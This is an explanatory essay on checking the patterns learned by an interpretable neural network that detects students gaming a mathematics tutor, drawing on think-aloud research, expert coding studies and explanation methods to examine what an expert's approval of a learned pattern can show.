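# Validating patterns learned by neural networks through think-aloud interviews with domain experts

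## What is being tested, and why an expert is asked

A neural network is a computer program that learns to make predictions from examples. After training, it may rely on combinations of features that no practitioner has described. Some of these combinations are discoveries, and others are noise or quirks of the data. One way to tell them apart is to show each combination to a domain expert, someone skilled in the subject of the predictions rather than in machine learning, such as a physician, a teacher or a coder of student behaviour. The expert judges whether the combination makes sense while thinking aloud, which means saying whatever comes to mind during the task without having to explain it.

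Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign have carried out this whole procedure for one behaviour that teachers will recognise even if they have no name for it.

### Gaming the system

A student games the system by trying to succeed in a learning program by exploiting its properties rather than learning the material, for example by guessing until something works or extracting the answer from the hints. *Gaming the System*, a retrospective by a researcher who helped coin the term, recounts that the group added gaming to a coding scheme alongside several other behaviours, with very little extra effort, and that the addition proved very productive. The category therefore began as something human coders identified.

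The data come from Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a program that sets multi-step mathematics problems and offers hints on demand. Pinto, Paquette and Bosch describe the dataset in *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks For Learner Modeling*. It contains the logged actions of 59 students over a school year, cut into 10,397 short sequences called clips. In earlier work, an expert labelled every clip and marked 708 of them (6.8%) as gaming. About 85% of the clips contain exactly five actions, and the network used as the example here learned only from those.

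An invented clip shows what the expert had to judge. A student must enter the cost of a seven-mile taxi ride. She asks for help and flicks through the hints in a couple of seconds, apparently to reach the last one (the "bottom-out" hint), which gives the answer. She types 24, which is wrong, then types it again in the same box too soon to have read the error message. She then types 25, also wrong, and 26, which the tutor accepts. Most people would call this gaming, since nothing suggests she worked out the fare. But a charitable reader could see a student who misread a hint, pressed a key twice and then corrected an arithmetic slip. Both readings fit the log, so the label records a person's judgement.

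### From labelled examples to learned patterns

Clips must be turned into numbers before a network can learn from them. In this dataset, each action is coded as a help request, a correct attempt or an incorrect attempt, along with yes-or-no features such as whether the student entered an answer similar to the previous one or reused the same answer in a different part of the problem. These features came from a study in which an expert reasoned aloud about clips and helped write down 13 patterns of gaming.

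During training, the network takes in a clip and multiplies and adds its numbers using weights, which are adjustable values that start out more or less arbitrary. This produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of gaming. A loss function measures how far *p* is from the expert's label. The usual one for yes-or-no labels, binary cross-entropy, equals −log(*p*) when the label is "gaming" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is "not gaming". If the expert marked a clip as gaming, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over thousands of clips. No one specifies which combinations of features matter, so training keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether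 or not it has anything to do with gaming.

A learned pattern is a combination of input features that the trained model uses as evidence for its prediction, in a form that a researcher can show to a person. Most networks do not store their patterns in such a form. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) presents one that does. Each of its patterns covers up to three consecutive actions and lists the features that must be present in each action. Any other features may vary. The network labels a clip as gaming if any of its 132 patterns matches. In one pattern, roughly, the student asks for help while searching for the bottom-out hint, makes a wrong guess that does not repeat a past attempt, and then repeats that guess in the same context without reading the error message. The first three actions of the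 taxi clip fit this pattern.

That pattern sounds reasonable. The interview has to show whether this is because it captures gaming or because almost any string of student errors can be made to sound like gaming.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Researchers normally judge a network on held-out data, meaning labelled examples they did not use to train it. Pinto and Paquette held out 2,170 clips for this test, trained on 5,249 others, and used a validation set of 1,313 more to tune the settings and choose the patterns.

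The plainest score is accuracy, the share of clips on which the network and the expert agree. It is a poor guide when the behaviour is rare. Take 100 clips, of which the expert has marked 10 as gaming, and a model that flags 12:

| | Expert: gaming | Expert: not gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Model: gaming | 6 | 6 |
| Model: not gaming | 4 | 84 |

The model agrees with the expert on 90 of the 100 clips, so its accuracy is 0.90. A program that answered "not gaming" every time would also score 0.90, without detecting any gaming. Three other measures distinguish the model from such a program.

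Precision is the share of flagged clips that the expert also marked as gaming, here 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the expert's gaming clips that the model caught, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model flags 12% of the clips and the expert flags 10%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be "gaming" on 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 of the clips and "not gaming" on 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792 of them. Chance agreement is therefore 0.804, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that never flags anything, because that program's chance agreement is already 0.90.

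The real network's results show why the correction matters. Pinto and Paquette report an accuracy of 0.909 on the held-out clips, which is lower than the 0.94 or so that always answering "not gaming" would achieve. The network's kappa is 0.319, its precision 0.324 and its recall 0.422. It finds gaming at a rate well above chance, though the expert had not marked about two in three of the clips it flags. The 13 expert patterns reached a kappa of 0.330 on the same clips, so by this measure the network is about as good as an expert's written-down knowledge.

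None of this shows that any particular pattern is meaningful. The scores describe all 132 patterns together, and there are too few test clips to evaluate each pattern separately. About 6% of the 2,170 clips are gaming, or roughly 130. The reported recall and precision imply that the network caught about 55 of these and flagged about 170 clips in all. The overall figures could be the same if twenty patterns accounted for nearly all the correct detections and the other 112 matched only a clip or two, or nothing. Pinto and Paquette did calculate precision for each pattern, but on the training clips, where a pattern that fits by chance looks as good as one that fits for a reason.

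They argue from the held-out performance that the network did not overfit, meaning it did not learn peculiarities of the training clips. The numbers only partly support this, since precision falls from 0.499 on the training clips to 0.324 on the held-out ones, and kappa from 0.541 to 0.319. Some patterns in the set work less well on new clips, but the totals don't show which ones.

More test clips from the same source would help rule out patterns that fit by chance, but not patterns that reflect quirks of the data. The held-out clips come from the same tutor, school year and labelling effort as the training clips. If a badly worded problem led honest students into the same two wrong answers, and the labelling expert tended to read that sequence as gaming, a pattern built on that sequence would also predict the label in the held-out data and be counted as a success.

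The score measures agreement with labels, and a detector can agree with labels without capturing what people care about. Earlier studies had frequently linked gaming with lower learning, but when *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* applied a previously validated gaming detector across the conditions of experiments with an algebra tutor, the gaming it detected had no association with learning. The researchers took this as a challenge to the detector's construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure), and their exploratory analysis suggested that contextual factors, which varied across and within the conditions, might contribute. The finding does not prove the detections wrong, since some students may game on steps they have already mastered and lose nothing by it, but it shows that a detector can pass validation and still leave its users unsure what it has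 detected.

### Why researchers turn to an expert

Pinto and colleagues planned to compare the learned patterns with the expert baseline, the patterns that experts had already stated, by measuring the distance between each learned pattern and each pattern in the baseline. A close match would be evidence that the network is picking up gaming. A learned pattern that resembles nothing in the baseline may be a novel form of gaming that is not obvious to people, or it may be nonsense, and the distance cannot distinguish the two. They therefore proposed showing the patterns to an expert in gaming, who would think aloud about each one and explain whether it made sense for detecting the behaviour.

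Experts are useful because they know things that the clips do not contain. Someone who has spent years watching students use tutoring programs has some idea of why a student would type the same wrong answer twice, and of what an honest struggle looks like. That knowledge is at least partly independent of the 10,397 clips.

Each pattern that goes into such an interview can turn out in one of four ways. The gaming examples here are hypothetical.

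- Known and valid. The pattern reflects gaming, and experts had already described it. A hunt for the bottom-out hint followed by two similar wrong answers would belong here, because it is among the 13 expert patterns.
- New and valid. The pattern reflects gaming and is absent from a stated body of prior knowledge. Perhaps some students make a deliberate error in order to get a more useful message from the tutor, and no expert had written this down.
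- Spurious but convincing. A spurious pattern predicts the label in the data at hand by chance, or through a feature of how the data were made, and not because of the thing studied. The badly worded problem would produce one, and an expert who sees only "two quick wrong answers in the same box" might well approve it.
- Spurious and recognised as such. The expert looks at the combination, can find no reason why a student who games would produce it, and rejects it.

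The interview makes fewer distinctions than this scheme, because an expert will approve a known pattern, a new one and a convincing spurious one alike. Comparison with the baseline can separate known patterns from new ones, but the expert's approval does not distinguish a discovery from a plausible error. The scheme also omits valid patterns that the expert wrongly rejects. These may be common, since a pattern nobody has thought of is likely to look odd, but rejecting one means a discovery is missed and does not create a false one.

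### The argument in five premises

The interview did take place. In the dissertation that completed the project, Pinto (2025), in *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, reports that the expert confirmed most of the patterns as valid indicators of gaming although the earlier expert model did not include them, and he presents this as a sign that such networks can serve as instruments of knowledge discovery. To get from "the expert approves this pattern" to "the model has found something new", one needs five premises:

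1. The pattern shown to the expert is one that the model uses. (The usual word for this is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually computes.) If the premise is false, the expert has approved a description that has no bearing on the predictions, and the approval tells us nothing about what the model found.

2. The expert's words report the expert's real grounds. If they do not, the approval may still be right, but nobody can use the transcript to check the reasoning behind it.

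3. The pattern was not already known. If it was, the model has rediscovered something, which is reassuring about the model and adds nothing to the understanding of gaming.

4. The pattern reflects the thing studied and not the way in which researchers collected the data. If this is false, the pattern may well disappear with a different tutor, a different school or a different person doing the labelling.

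5. The expert would probably have rejected the pattern had it been meaningless. If experts approve nonsense about as readily as they approve sense, their approval is no evidence at all.

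## What thinking aloud can reveal about an expert's judgement

Most of the support for the premise that experts thinking aloud give their real reasons comes from a theory two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University published in 1980, and from later attempts to test it.

### A theory of verbal reports

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) sought to establish when a person's account of their own thinking can count as data, like a response time or an eye movement. Their answer uses a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to retrieve an item from it before they can report that item. Storing a new item in long-term memory takes roughly eight to ten seconds, so many passing thoughts are never stored.

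If this account is right, people can report what they are attending to at that moment, but little else. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can say "315" before reaching 765, because they have to keep that intermediate result in mind. Someone who adds 3 and 4 can only say "7", because the answer comes from long-term memory in one step.

Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports into three levels by how much work it takes to put the thought into words. At Level 1, the thought is already in words or numbers, such as "315", and the person only has to say it. At Level 2, the thought has some other form and the person has to translate it. For example, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, trained their participants by having them count the windows in a friend's house. Someone who counts by picturing the house has to put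 the picture into words. Ericsson and Simon expect this translation to take time but to leave the sequence of thoughts largely unchanged.

Level 3 covers reports that require further thinking. A driver who must announce every traffic hazard has to keep checking whether each new thing on the road counts as one. A person who must give a reason for every move in a puzzle has to come up with reasons. The reporting then becomes part of the task and may change how the person does it. Ericsson and Simon's later book, *Protocol Analysis* (1993), reserves the term "thinking aloud" for Levels 1 and 2.

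An invented coder looking at the taxi clip might produce all three:

| Level | What the coder says | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "24. 24 again. 25." | Numbers the coder is reading |
| 2 | "She's racing through those hints." | An impression of speed, put into words |
| 3 | "It's gaming, because anyone who had read the message would have changed the answer." | An argument the coder builds when someone asks for a reason |

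The same sentence can belong to different levels. If the coder was already thinking about the error message, the last remark is a Level 1 report. But Ericsson and Simon observe that people who simply think aloud seldom mention motives or reasons unless the instructions call for them. A researcher wants an expert's reasons most of all, and asking whether a learned pattern makes sense mostly calls for a Level 3 report.

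The theory also implies that experts will have less to report, because with practice people get faster and stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task. Recognising something familiar may take a tenth of a second or less, and only the result reaches short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon cite observations that chess grandmasters tend not to voice the information that leads them straight to a move. A coder who has labelled thousands of clips may likewise not mention features they used, so failing to mention a feature is poor evidence that the coder ignored it.

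### Reports during the task and reports after it

A person gives a concurrent report while doing the task, and a retrospective report afterwards, based on what they can still remember. Ericsson and Simon accept retrospective reports if the task was short and the question comes immediately and is about that one occasion. They distrust general questions at the end of a long session, such as how the person did all the tasks. The person may answer by generalising from a few remembered cases, or by working out how one ought to do such a task, and neither the researcher nor the person can easily tell which.

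Interviewers who press experts to explain a skill may get a false rule, even when the skill is real. In an experiment by Rommetveit and Kvale, a boy played a wheel of fortune on which patterns signalled whether he would win, and he learned to anticipate the result correctly. When the experimenters asked him how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he truthfully said he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the actual signals.

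The wording of a question matters for a similar reason. If an interviewer asks, "Did you look at the pause before the second answer?", the coder could say "yes" without having noticed the pause, because the question already mentions it. If the coder mentions the pause unprompted, that is stronger evidence of having noticed it, because the remark would be much harder to explain otherwise.

### Tests of the theory

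To find out whether talking changes thinking, researchers compare people who talk during a task with people who do it in silence. In one of the experiments that Ericsson and Simon review, Karpf had 40 people solve discrimination problems aloud and 20 people solve the same problems silently. The groups solved about equally many, but the talkers took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith had some participants state a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between pegs. These participants found shorter solutions than the others and later did better on a harder version of the puzzle, apparently because having to justify their moves made them plan the moves.

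The largest test of whether thinking aloud affects performance is a 2011 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Fox, Ericsson and Best. It covers 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. By Hertzum and Holmegaard's count, 47 of the studies concerned thinking aloud and 27 concerned explanation. When people voiced their thoughts without having to describe or explain them, the correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, which means talking was associated with about 0.1% of the variation in performance. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. All kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

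Ericsson was testing his own theory there, and other researchers have found exceptions to it. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem: anagrams, choices between two gambles, visual pattern puzzles, and sums of three three-digit numbers. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the sums by 14. It made no significant difference to accuracy on the anagrams or the visual puzzles. The results for the gambles and visual puzzles conflict with the theory, which implies that thinking aloud could affect accuracy on the visual puzzles but should not affect it on the gambles.

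Russo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between talking and silence when the four tasks were combined. The near-zero average in the meta-analysis could likewise hide opposite effects on different tasks. Fox, Ericsson and Best did allow for whether a task was mainly visual, but that would not separate the gambles from the sums, since both consist of numbers. Russo and colleagues conclude that the only way to be sure is to include a silent group and compare. They tentatively suggest that talking improved accuracy on the gambles because people may work harder when they expect others to hear their mistakes. If so, a coder who thinks aloud beside a researcher may judge clips more carefully than when labelling thousands of them alone, and the transcript would describe a better procedure than the one that produced the labels.

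A second exception involves a task closer to coding. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 students to interpret graphs relating three variables. The graphs stayed in view throughout, as a clip does for someone reading it. Students who studied the graphs silently before speaking interpreted more correctly than students who thought aloud from the start. The study is small, with 15 students in each condition, but it is a reason not to assume that reading structured data aloud is harmless.

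Putting judgements into words may also impair those that people make by eye. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that describing a face in words made people worse at recognising it later, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Ericsson and Simon reply that such experiments ask for more than thinking aloud. This defends their theory of thinking aloud, but it doesn't cover an interviewer who asks an expert to describe what gaming looks like, because that request also goes beyond thinking aloud.

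There is less disagreement about retrospective reports. Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. On the sums, students who talked while working voiced an average of 3.6 early steps per problem. Students who reported afterwards with only their answers in view recalled 0.6, while those who could see the original problem reported 5.2. Russo and colleagues attributed the low figure to forgetting and took the high one as a sign of fabrication, since a person looking at a sum can work out what they must have done. They had no perfect record of the students' thinking, so they couldn't determine how much was invented. But showing people the original material may produce fuller accounts that are no more accurate.

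### Reasons people give without knowing the causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued more radically that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On their account, when people are asked why they did something, they consult a theory about what would plausibly cause such behaviour and report what it suggests. The answer feels like a memory to them, but an observer with the same theory could give the same answer.

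Some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from experiments on attitude change. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice tended to move towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion, unaware that it had changed. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as the reason.

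A coder could make the same kind of mistake by labelling a clip as gaming because of its overall pace, then pointing to the repeated answer because repeated answers are a well-known sign of gaming. The explanation may be a good theory of gaming, but it is a false report of how the coder made that judgement. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people sometimes give the right cause, but only when it is noticeable and seems plausible. This matters for discovery because a sign of gaming that nobody has described is unlikely to seem plausible in advance, so an expert could respond to it for years without mentioning it.

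Ericsson and Simon reply that most of this evidence comes from kinds of question that their theory already rules out. In one experiment, the researchers asked people why they had accepted more electric shock than average. Nobody can answer that from memory, because the answer depends on how other people behaved. In other experiments, the researchers asked too late, or asked what the person would have done in different circumstances. Ericsson and Simon also point out that Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking, which is nearly everything that Ericsson and Simon claim people can report.

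Concurrent reports also have a much better record. Dulany and O'Connell repeated an experiment that had seemed to show people stating one rule while following another. Their participants said where each card would go before sorting it, and they put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This makes it hard to dismiss such reports in general, but it does not show that people know what led them to adopt a rule.

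Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argued that the data do not hold up when checked for demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong conclusion from the stocking experiment because they confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper could truthfully report that she compared the pairs and chose one, and still not know that its position had influenced her.

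That distinction seems to me the useful one for interviews with experts, whichever side has the better of the wider argument.

What a coder says while thinking aloud is usually reliable evidence of what she looked at and what she concluded, but much weaker evidence of which observations influenced her conclusion. To establish that, researchers need other evidence, such as whether her stated rule predicts her labels on new clips.

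### Writing down how an expert recognises gaming

Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker ran this kind of check in *Towards Understanding Expert Coding of Student Disengagement in Online Learning* (2014), the study that the 13 expert patterns come from. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what a skilled person notices, knows and decides while doing a job. These methods usually combine observation, interviews and thinking aloud, because none of the three gives a full account alone. The elicitor is the person who draws out the expert's knowledge and writes it down.

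The elicitor began as an apprentice and learned to code clips for gaming. This training helps because experts talk in fragments about things they find obvious, and an elicitor who knows the task can follow them without constantly asking what they mean. A learner also still has to work through steps that the expert no longer attends to, and so may notice those that the expert would leave out of a verbal report.

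In the next stage, the expert coded real clips while thinking aloud, and the elicitor kept prompts to a minimum. This stage comes closest to what Ericsson and Simon recommend, because the expert was doing a familiar task on actual cases and reporting their thoughts during the judgement. A simple request to keep talking gives the expert no hint about which features the elicitor hopes to hear about.

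The elicitor then turned the expert's remarks into explicit rules that a computer could apply. Some rules interpret single actions, for example as a guess or a search for the bottom-out hint. Others combine these interpretations into sequences that count as gaming. When the rules classified a clip differently from the expert, the elicitor discussed the clip with the expert, and these discussions led to revisions of the rules.

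Going back to the misclassified clips directs attention to cases where the written account is known to be incomplete, and it may bring out distinctions that never came up in the earlier sessions. But the expert now has the clip in view and a disagreement to explain. This is close to the condition in which Russo and colleagues' students reported more steps, on average, than students who talked while working. Some of the expert's explanations may therefore be new reasoning rather than a record of how they first judged the clip. This need not matter for building a detector, since a rule can work even if it isn't based on an accurate memory, but it matters more for claiming that the rule describes how the expert thinks.

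The process ended with 13 patterns, after the researchers had discarded some other candidates. One of them, written out in full, runs as follows:

- The student asks for help and moves through the hints quickly enough to be searching for the bottom-out hint.
- The student then enters a wrong answer.
- The student then enters another wrong answer that is similar to the one before.

Another involves no help at all:

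- The student enters a wrong answer.
- The student then enters a similar answer in the same part of the problem, and it is also wrong.
- The student then enters a further similar answer in the same part of the problem, whether right or wrong.

The remaining patterns involve much the same behaviors, including guessing rapidly, trying the same answer in a different part of the problem, and moving to another step before the current one is correct.

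The end of the taxi clip fits the second of these patterns because the student enters 24, then 25, then 26 in the same box. The pattern has no condition about time, so the clip would still fit if she had spent a minute on each answer. A person reading that slower clip could take the long pauses as a sign of honest effort, but a program that applies only this pattern could not.

### What the expert could not state precisely

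The 13 patterns agreed with the expert's labels at a kappa of 0.430 on the clips used to develop the rules and 0.330 on unseen clips. Two human coders who judge such clips independently reach about 0.60, which is a more sensible standard than perfect agreement.

The two shortfalls probably have different causes. The drop from 0.430 to 0.330 suggests that some of the rules fit peculiarities of the clips the researchers had worked with. But this cannot explain why the rules fell short of human agreement even on those clips. Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is in a sample, so the comparison with 0.60 is only rough. Still, the most likely explanation for that gap is that human coders share something the rules do not capture.

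An expert can see that a student went through the hints too fast to read them, but could not say exactly how many seconds count as too fast. A program needs an exact limit. With a limit of three seconds per hint, it would classify a student who takes 2.9 seconds as searching for the answer but not one who takes 3.1, which is not how experts think. The right limit also depends on the length of the hint and whether the student has seen it before, and an expert can take both into account without forming a rule about them.

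The expert could also recognise two answers as similar without being able to define similarity exactly. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one answer into the other. The distance from 24 to 25 is 1, which seems right for someone trying nearby numbers. But the distance from 19 to 20 is 2, although these numbers are just as close, and the distance from 19 to 99 is only 1. The distance from 1/2 to 0.5 is 3, although they are the same number. A student who changes 7x + 3 to 7x − 3 edits only one character, but may have thought carefully about the sign.

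Ericsson and Simon's theory offers an explanation for both gaps. On this account, the expert attends to "too fast" or "nearly the same answer", but the number of seconds or characters never enters short-term memory, so the expert can't report it, however good the interviewer. Pressing for a figure would risk repeating what happened with the boy and the wheel of fortune. Researchers can instead choose the threshold that best reproduces the expert's labels, but then the number comes from the data rather than from anything the expert said.

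Ericsson and Simon describe an older experiment that shows the same loss in a simpler setting. People learned a concept, wrote down their rule for it, and sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again using only their written rules, and so did other people who had never seen the experiment. The learners' second sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorts than with their own first ones. All the sorts were fairly similar, so the written rules captured much of what the learners knew. But the learners had evidently known something that they did not write down, and a week later they were no better than the strangers at recovering it from the rules.

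The 13 patterns are probably incomplete in the same way. A learned pattern that is not among them may be new to everyone, or expert coders may already respond to it without being able to put it into words.

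## Extracting patterns that an expert can read and that the model really uses

Suppose a network flags a clip because the student was working on a particular problem, but the explanation software attributes the flag to two similar wrong answers in a row. A gaming expert will probably approve this explanation, since two similar wrong answers often indicate gaming. But the network did not use those answers, so the expert will have approved a pattern that only the explanation software produced.

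That explanation is plausible, meaning it agrees with human intuition, but unfaithful, because it misreports what the model computes. Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible. They count plausibility as a precondition of intelligibility, and stability (similar explanations for similar inputs) as a precondition of faithfulness. They treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, such as overfitting.

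This advice is sensible for someone building a detector, because most surprises there are faults. It suits a search for discoveries less well, because a valid new pattern may also look odd. The expert can also judge only whether a pattern is plausible. An expert in gaming knows how students behave but cannot see what the network does with its inputs, so researchers have to establish faithfulness before the interview.

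### Explanations fitted to a finished model

Post-hoc techniques explain a model after it has been trained. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, need only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP gives each feature a share of the prediction by averaging how much the prediction changes when that feature is added to different combinations of the others.

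The shares that SHAP assigns to features can hide whether a model relies on a combination of behaviours, which an expert needs to know to judge the pattern. One detector might output 1 only if a student both races through the hints and enters two similar answers, while another might output 1 if the student does either. When a clip with both behaviours is compared with a clip with neither, basic SHAP gives each feature a share of 0.5 under both detectors. An expert would see the same explanation for both, although the first detector requires the combination and the second flags every student who enters two similar answers.

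Pinto and Paquette point out that post-hoc techniques often give different explanations of the same prediction, and that even experts may be unable to decide which to trust. Letting the expert pick the explanation that seems most sensible would not solve this, because it would favour what the expert already believed.

Researchers can also show the expert a cluster of inputs that strongly activate some part of the network. The examples are real, but the expert has to guess what they have in common. For example, twenty clips that all contain rapid guessing may also come from the same problem, and the network may be responding to the problem rather than to the guessing.

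Researchers who study large language models often have a language model do this guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, typically with fewer than 1% of them active at once. These features have no names after training, so a language model reads text that activates a feature and writes a label for it. A language model often scores the label too.

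Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, examined how well such labels explain the features they describe. They used 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight language model, with three machine-written labels for each. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours labelling and gave between 85 and 106 features a final category by hand. Classifiers trained on their judgements sorted the rest. In total, 45 to 51% of the features were categorised as "well-explained". Most of the others, 43 to 46% of the whole set, had readable labels too, but their example texts shared no coherent pattern.

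Automatic scores did little to expose the incoherent features. When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers with fixed cut-offs on the scores, the cut-offs classified 58% of these features as "well explained" and correctly identified only 10%. The researchers identified 67 to 87% in their sessions. These percentages depend on a reference set of 233 features that one of the paper's authors labelled with help from a language model, so they measure agreement with another judgement rather than with a known truth.

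The researchers were not very reliable on their own either. Kim and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results. Each researcher's session scored about 0.4, barely above the cut-offs' 0.36. The automatic sorting caused much of the low score, since the labels researchers gave by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65.

Reading the machine's label first could also mislead. One researcher read the label "missing", searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. The researcher then noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" on a closer look and reversed the decision. The same researcher reversed two other decisions in this way, while the two who studied the examples first showed no such effect.

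An accurate label can hide an odd feature. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but a separate feature responded to "state". Both labels were correct, and a researcher noticed the arbitrary boundary between the features only by comparing them. An expert who judges learned patterns one at a time could miss the same kind of problem.

### A network whose weights are the patterns

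Pinto and Paquette constrained the network so that its weights can serve as the explanation, which avoids fitting a separate one. Each pattern is then a definite claim that the network will label any clip with these features in this order as gaming. This fits the standard set in *rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that the claims of interpretability methods should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

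Their network is convolutional, so it compares small grids of weights, called filters, with each stretch of the input in turn. The input is a clip laid out as a grid, with a column for each action and a row for each feature. A cell contains 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Each filter covers three columns because the expert's patterns were most often three actions long. A blank column at each end of the clip allows shorter patterns to match at the edges.

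In an ordinary network, a filter might contain weights such as 0.73 and −0.21, which have no obvious translation into behaviour. Pinto and Paquette added four penalties to the usual loss, binary cross-entropy (BCE), to push the filters into a readable form:

L = L_BCE + γ₁L_bin + γ₂L_min + γ₃L_sub + γ₄L_poss

Each γ is a number that sets how heavily a penalty counts. The binarising penalty pushes every weight *W* towards 0 or 1:

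L_bin = Σ |W² − W|

The sum runs over all the weights in all the filters. Weights of 0 and 1 add nothing to it because they equal their own squares. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.25, and a weight of 0.9 adds 0.09. Rounding the weights would not work during training, because a rounded value changes in jumps and training requires calculating the effect of very small changes.

The other penalties concern what a filter may contain:

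- L_min penalises actions with many 1s, in order to keep the patterns short.
- L_sub penalises a filter that requires more than one type of submission in the same action. No action can be both a help request and a wrong answer.
- L_poss penalises a filter that requires both help-related and answer-related features in the same action. It squares the average weight of each group and takes the smaller result, which is zero if either group is empty. Without this penalty, the network could learn filters that no clip can ever match.

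Readable filters alone would not make the whole network readable, because a convolutional network normally has another layer that multiplies each filter's result by a learned weight before adding the results together. Someone who saw only the filters would not know whether one counted ten times as much as another, or whether some counted as evidence against gaming.

Pinto and Paquette replaced that layer with a fixed rule. The network takes a filter's highest score anywhere in the clip and divides it by the number of 1s in the filter. The result is 1 if the clip contains every required feature and less than 1 otherwise. Features marked 0 in the filter do not affect the match. A steep S-shaped function, with a threshold typically about 0.99, then turns a complete match into roughly 1 and anything less into roughly 0. One complete match is enough for the network to label the clip "gaming".

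These constraints make the network hard to train, so Pinto and Paquette began with an ordinary layer and phased in the exact-match rule and the penalties. If they introduced the binarising penalty too early, the weights got stuck. If they introduced exact matching too late, the network had difficulty learning filters that matched any clip completely. Even in the best order, learning eventually stopped, which they traced to the combination of binary weights and exact matching. One likely reason is that the steep function is nearly flat away from its threshold, so a small change in a weight barely changes the loss.

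To address this, they restarted training repeatedly. They ran 50 "eras" of 200 passes each through the training clips. At the end of each era, they saved the filters, gave new starting weights to any that were empty or had a precision below 0.3, and relaxed the penalties before starting again. They describe this as workable but not ideal.

### Matching one filter to one clip

The taxi clip from the first section shows how the matching works. The filter below is a simplified version of the learned pattern described there, with paraphrased feature names. The clip has five actions: a help request, 24, 24 again, 25 and 26.

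| Feature | Filter: action 1 | Filter: action 2 | Filter: action 3 | Clip: help | Clip: 24 | Clip: 24 | Clip: 25 | Clip: 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help request | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searching for bottom-out hint | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer not tried before | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats last answer in same box | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
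| Error message not read | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network scores the filter against the first three actions of the clip by multiplying each cell of the filter by the corresponding cell of the clip and adding the results. The help request contributes 2, the first 24 contributes 2, and the second 24 contributes 3, for a total of 7. Dividing by the number of 1s in the filter, which is also seven, gives 1, so the network labels the clip as gaming.

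The filter can take four other positions on the clip, including those that overlap a blank column at either end. Their scores are 1, 2, 2 and 1, but the network keeps only the highest score, so these four don't affect the result.

If the student had waited long enough to read the error message before entering 24 again, the score would have fallen to 6. Since 6/7 is about 0.86, below the threshold, this filter would no longer match. The clip might still count as gaming because of a different filter.

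So the filters faithfully show how the network treats the cells of the grid, but the feature names contain information that the network doesn't receive. In the row called "searching for bottom-out hint", the network receives only a 1, which a rule assigns when the student moves through the hints fast enough. An expert also reads the name, which describes an intention that sounds like gaming even before the expert has read the rest of the pattern.

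Rewriting a pattern can widen the gap between what the expert reads and what the network uses. Pinto and Paquette suggest presenting the patterns as grids, bullet points or sentences written by a language model. A sentence is easier to read than a grid, but if the language model attributes a motive to the student, the expert will judge something the network never used.

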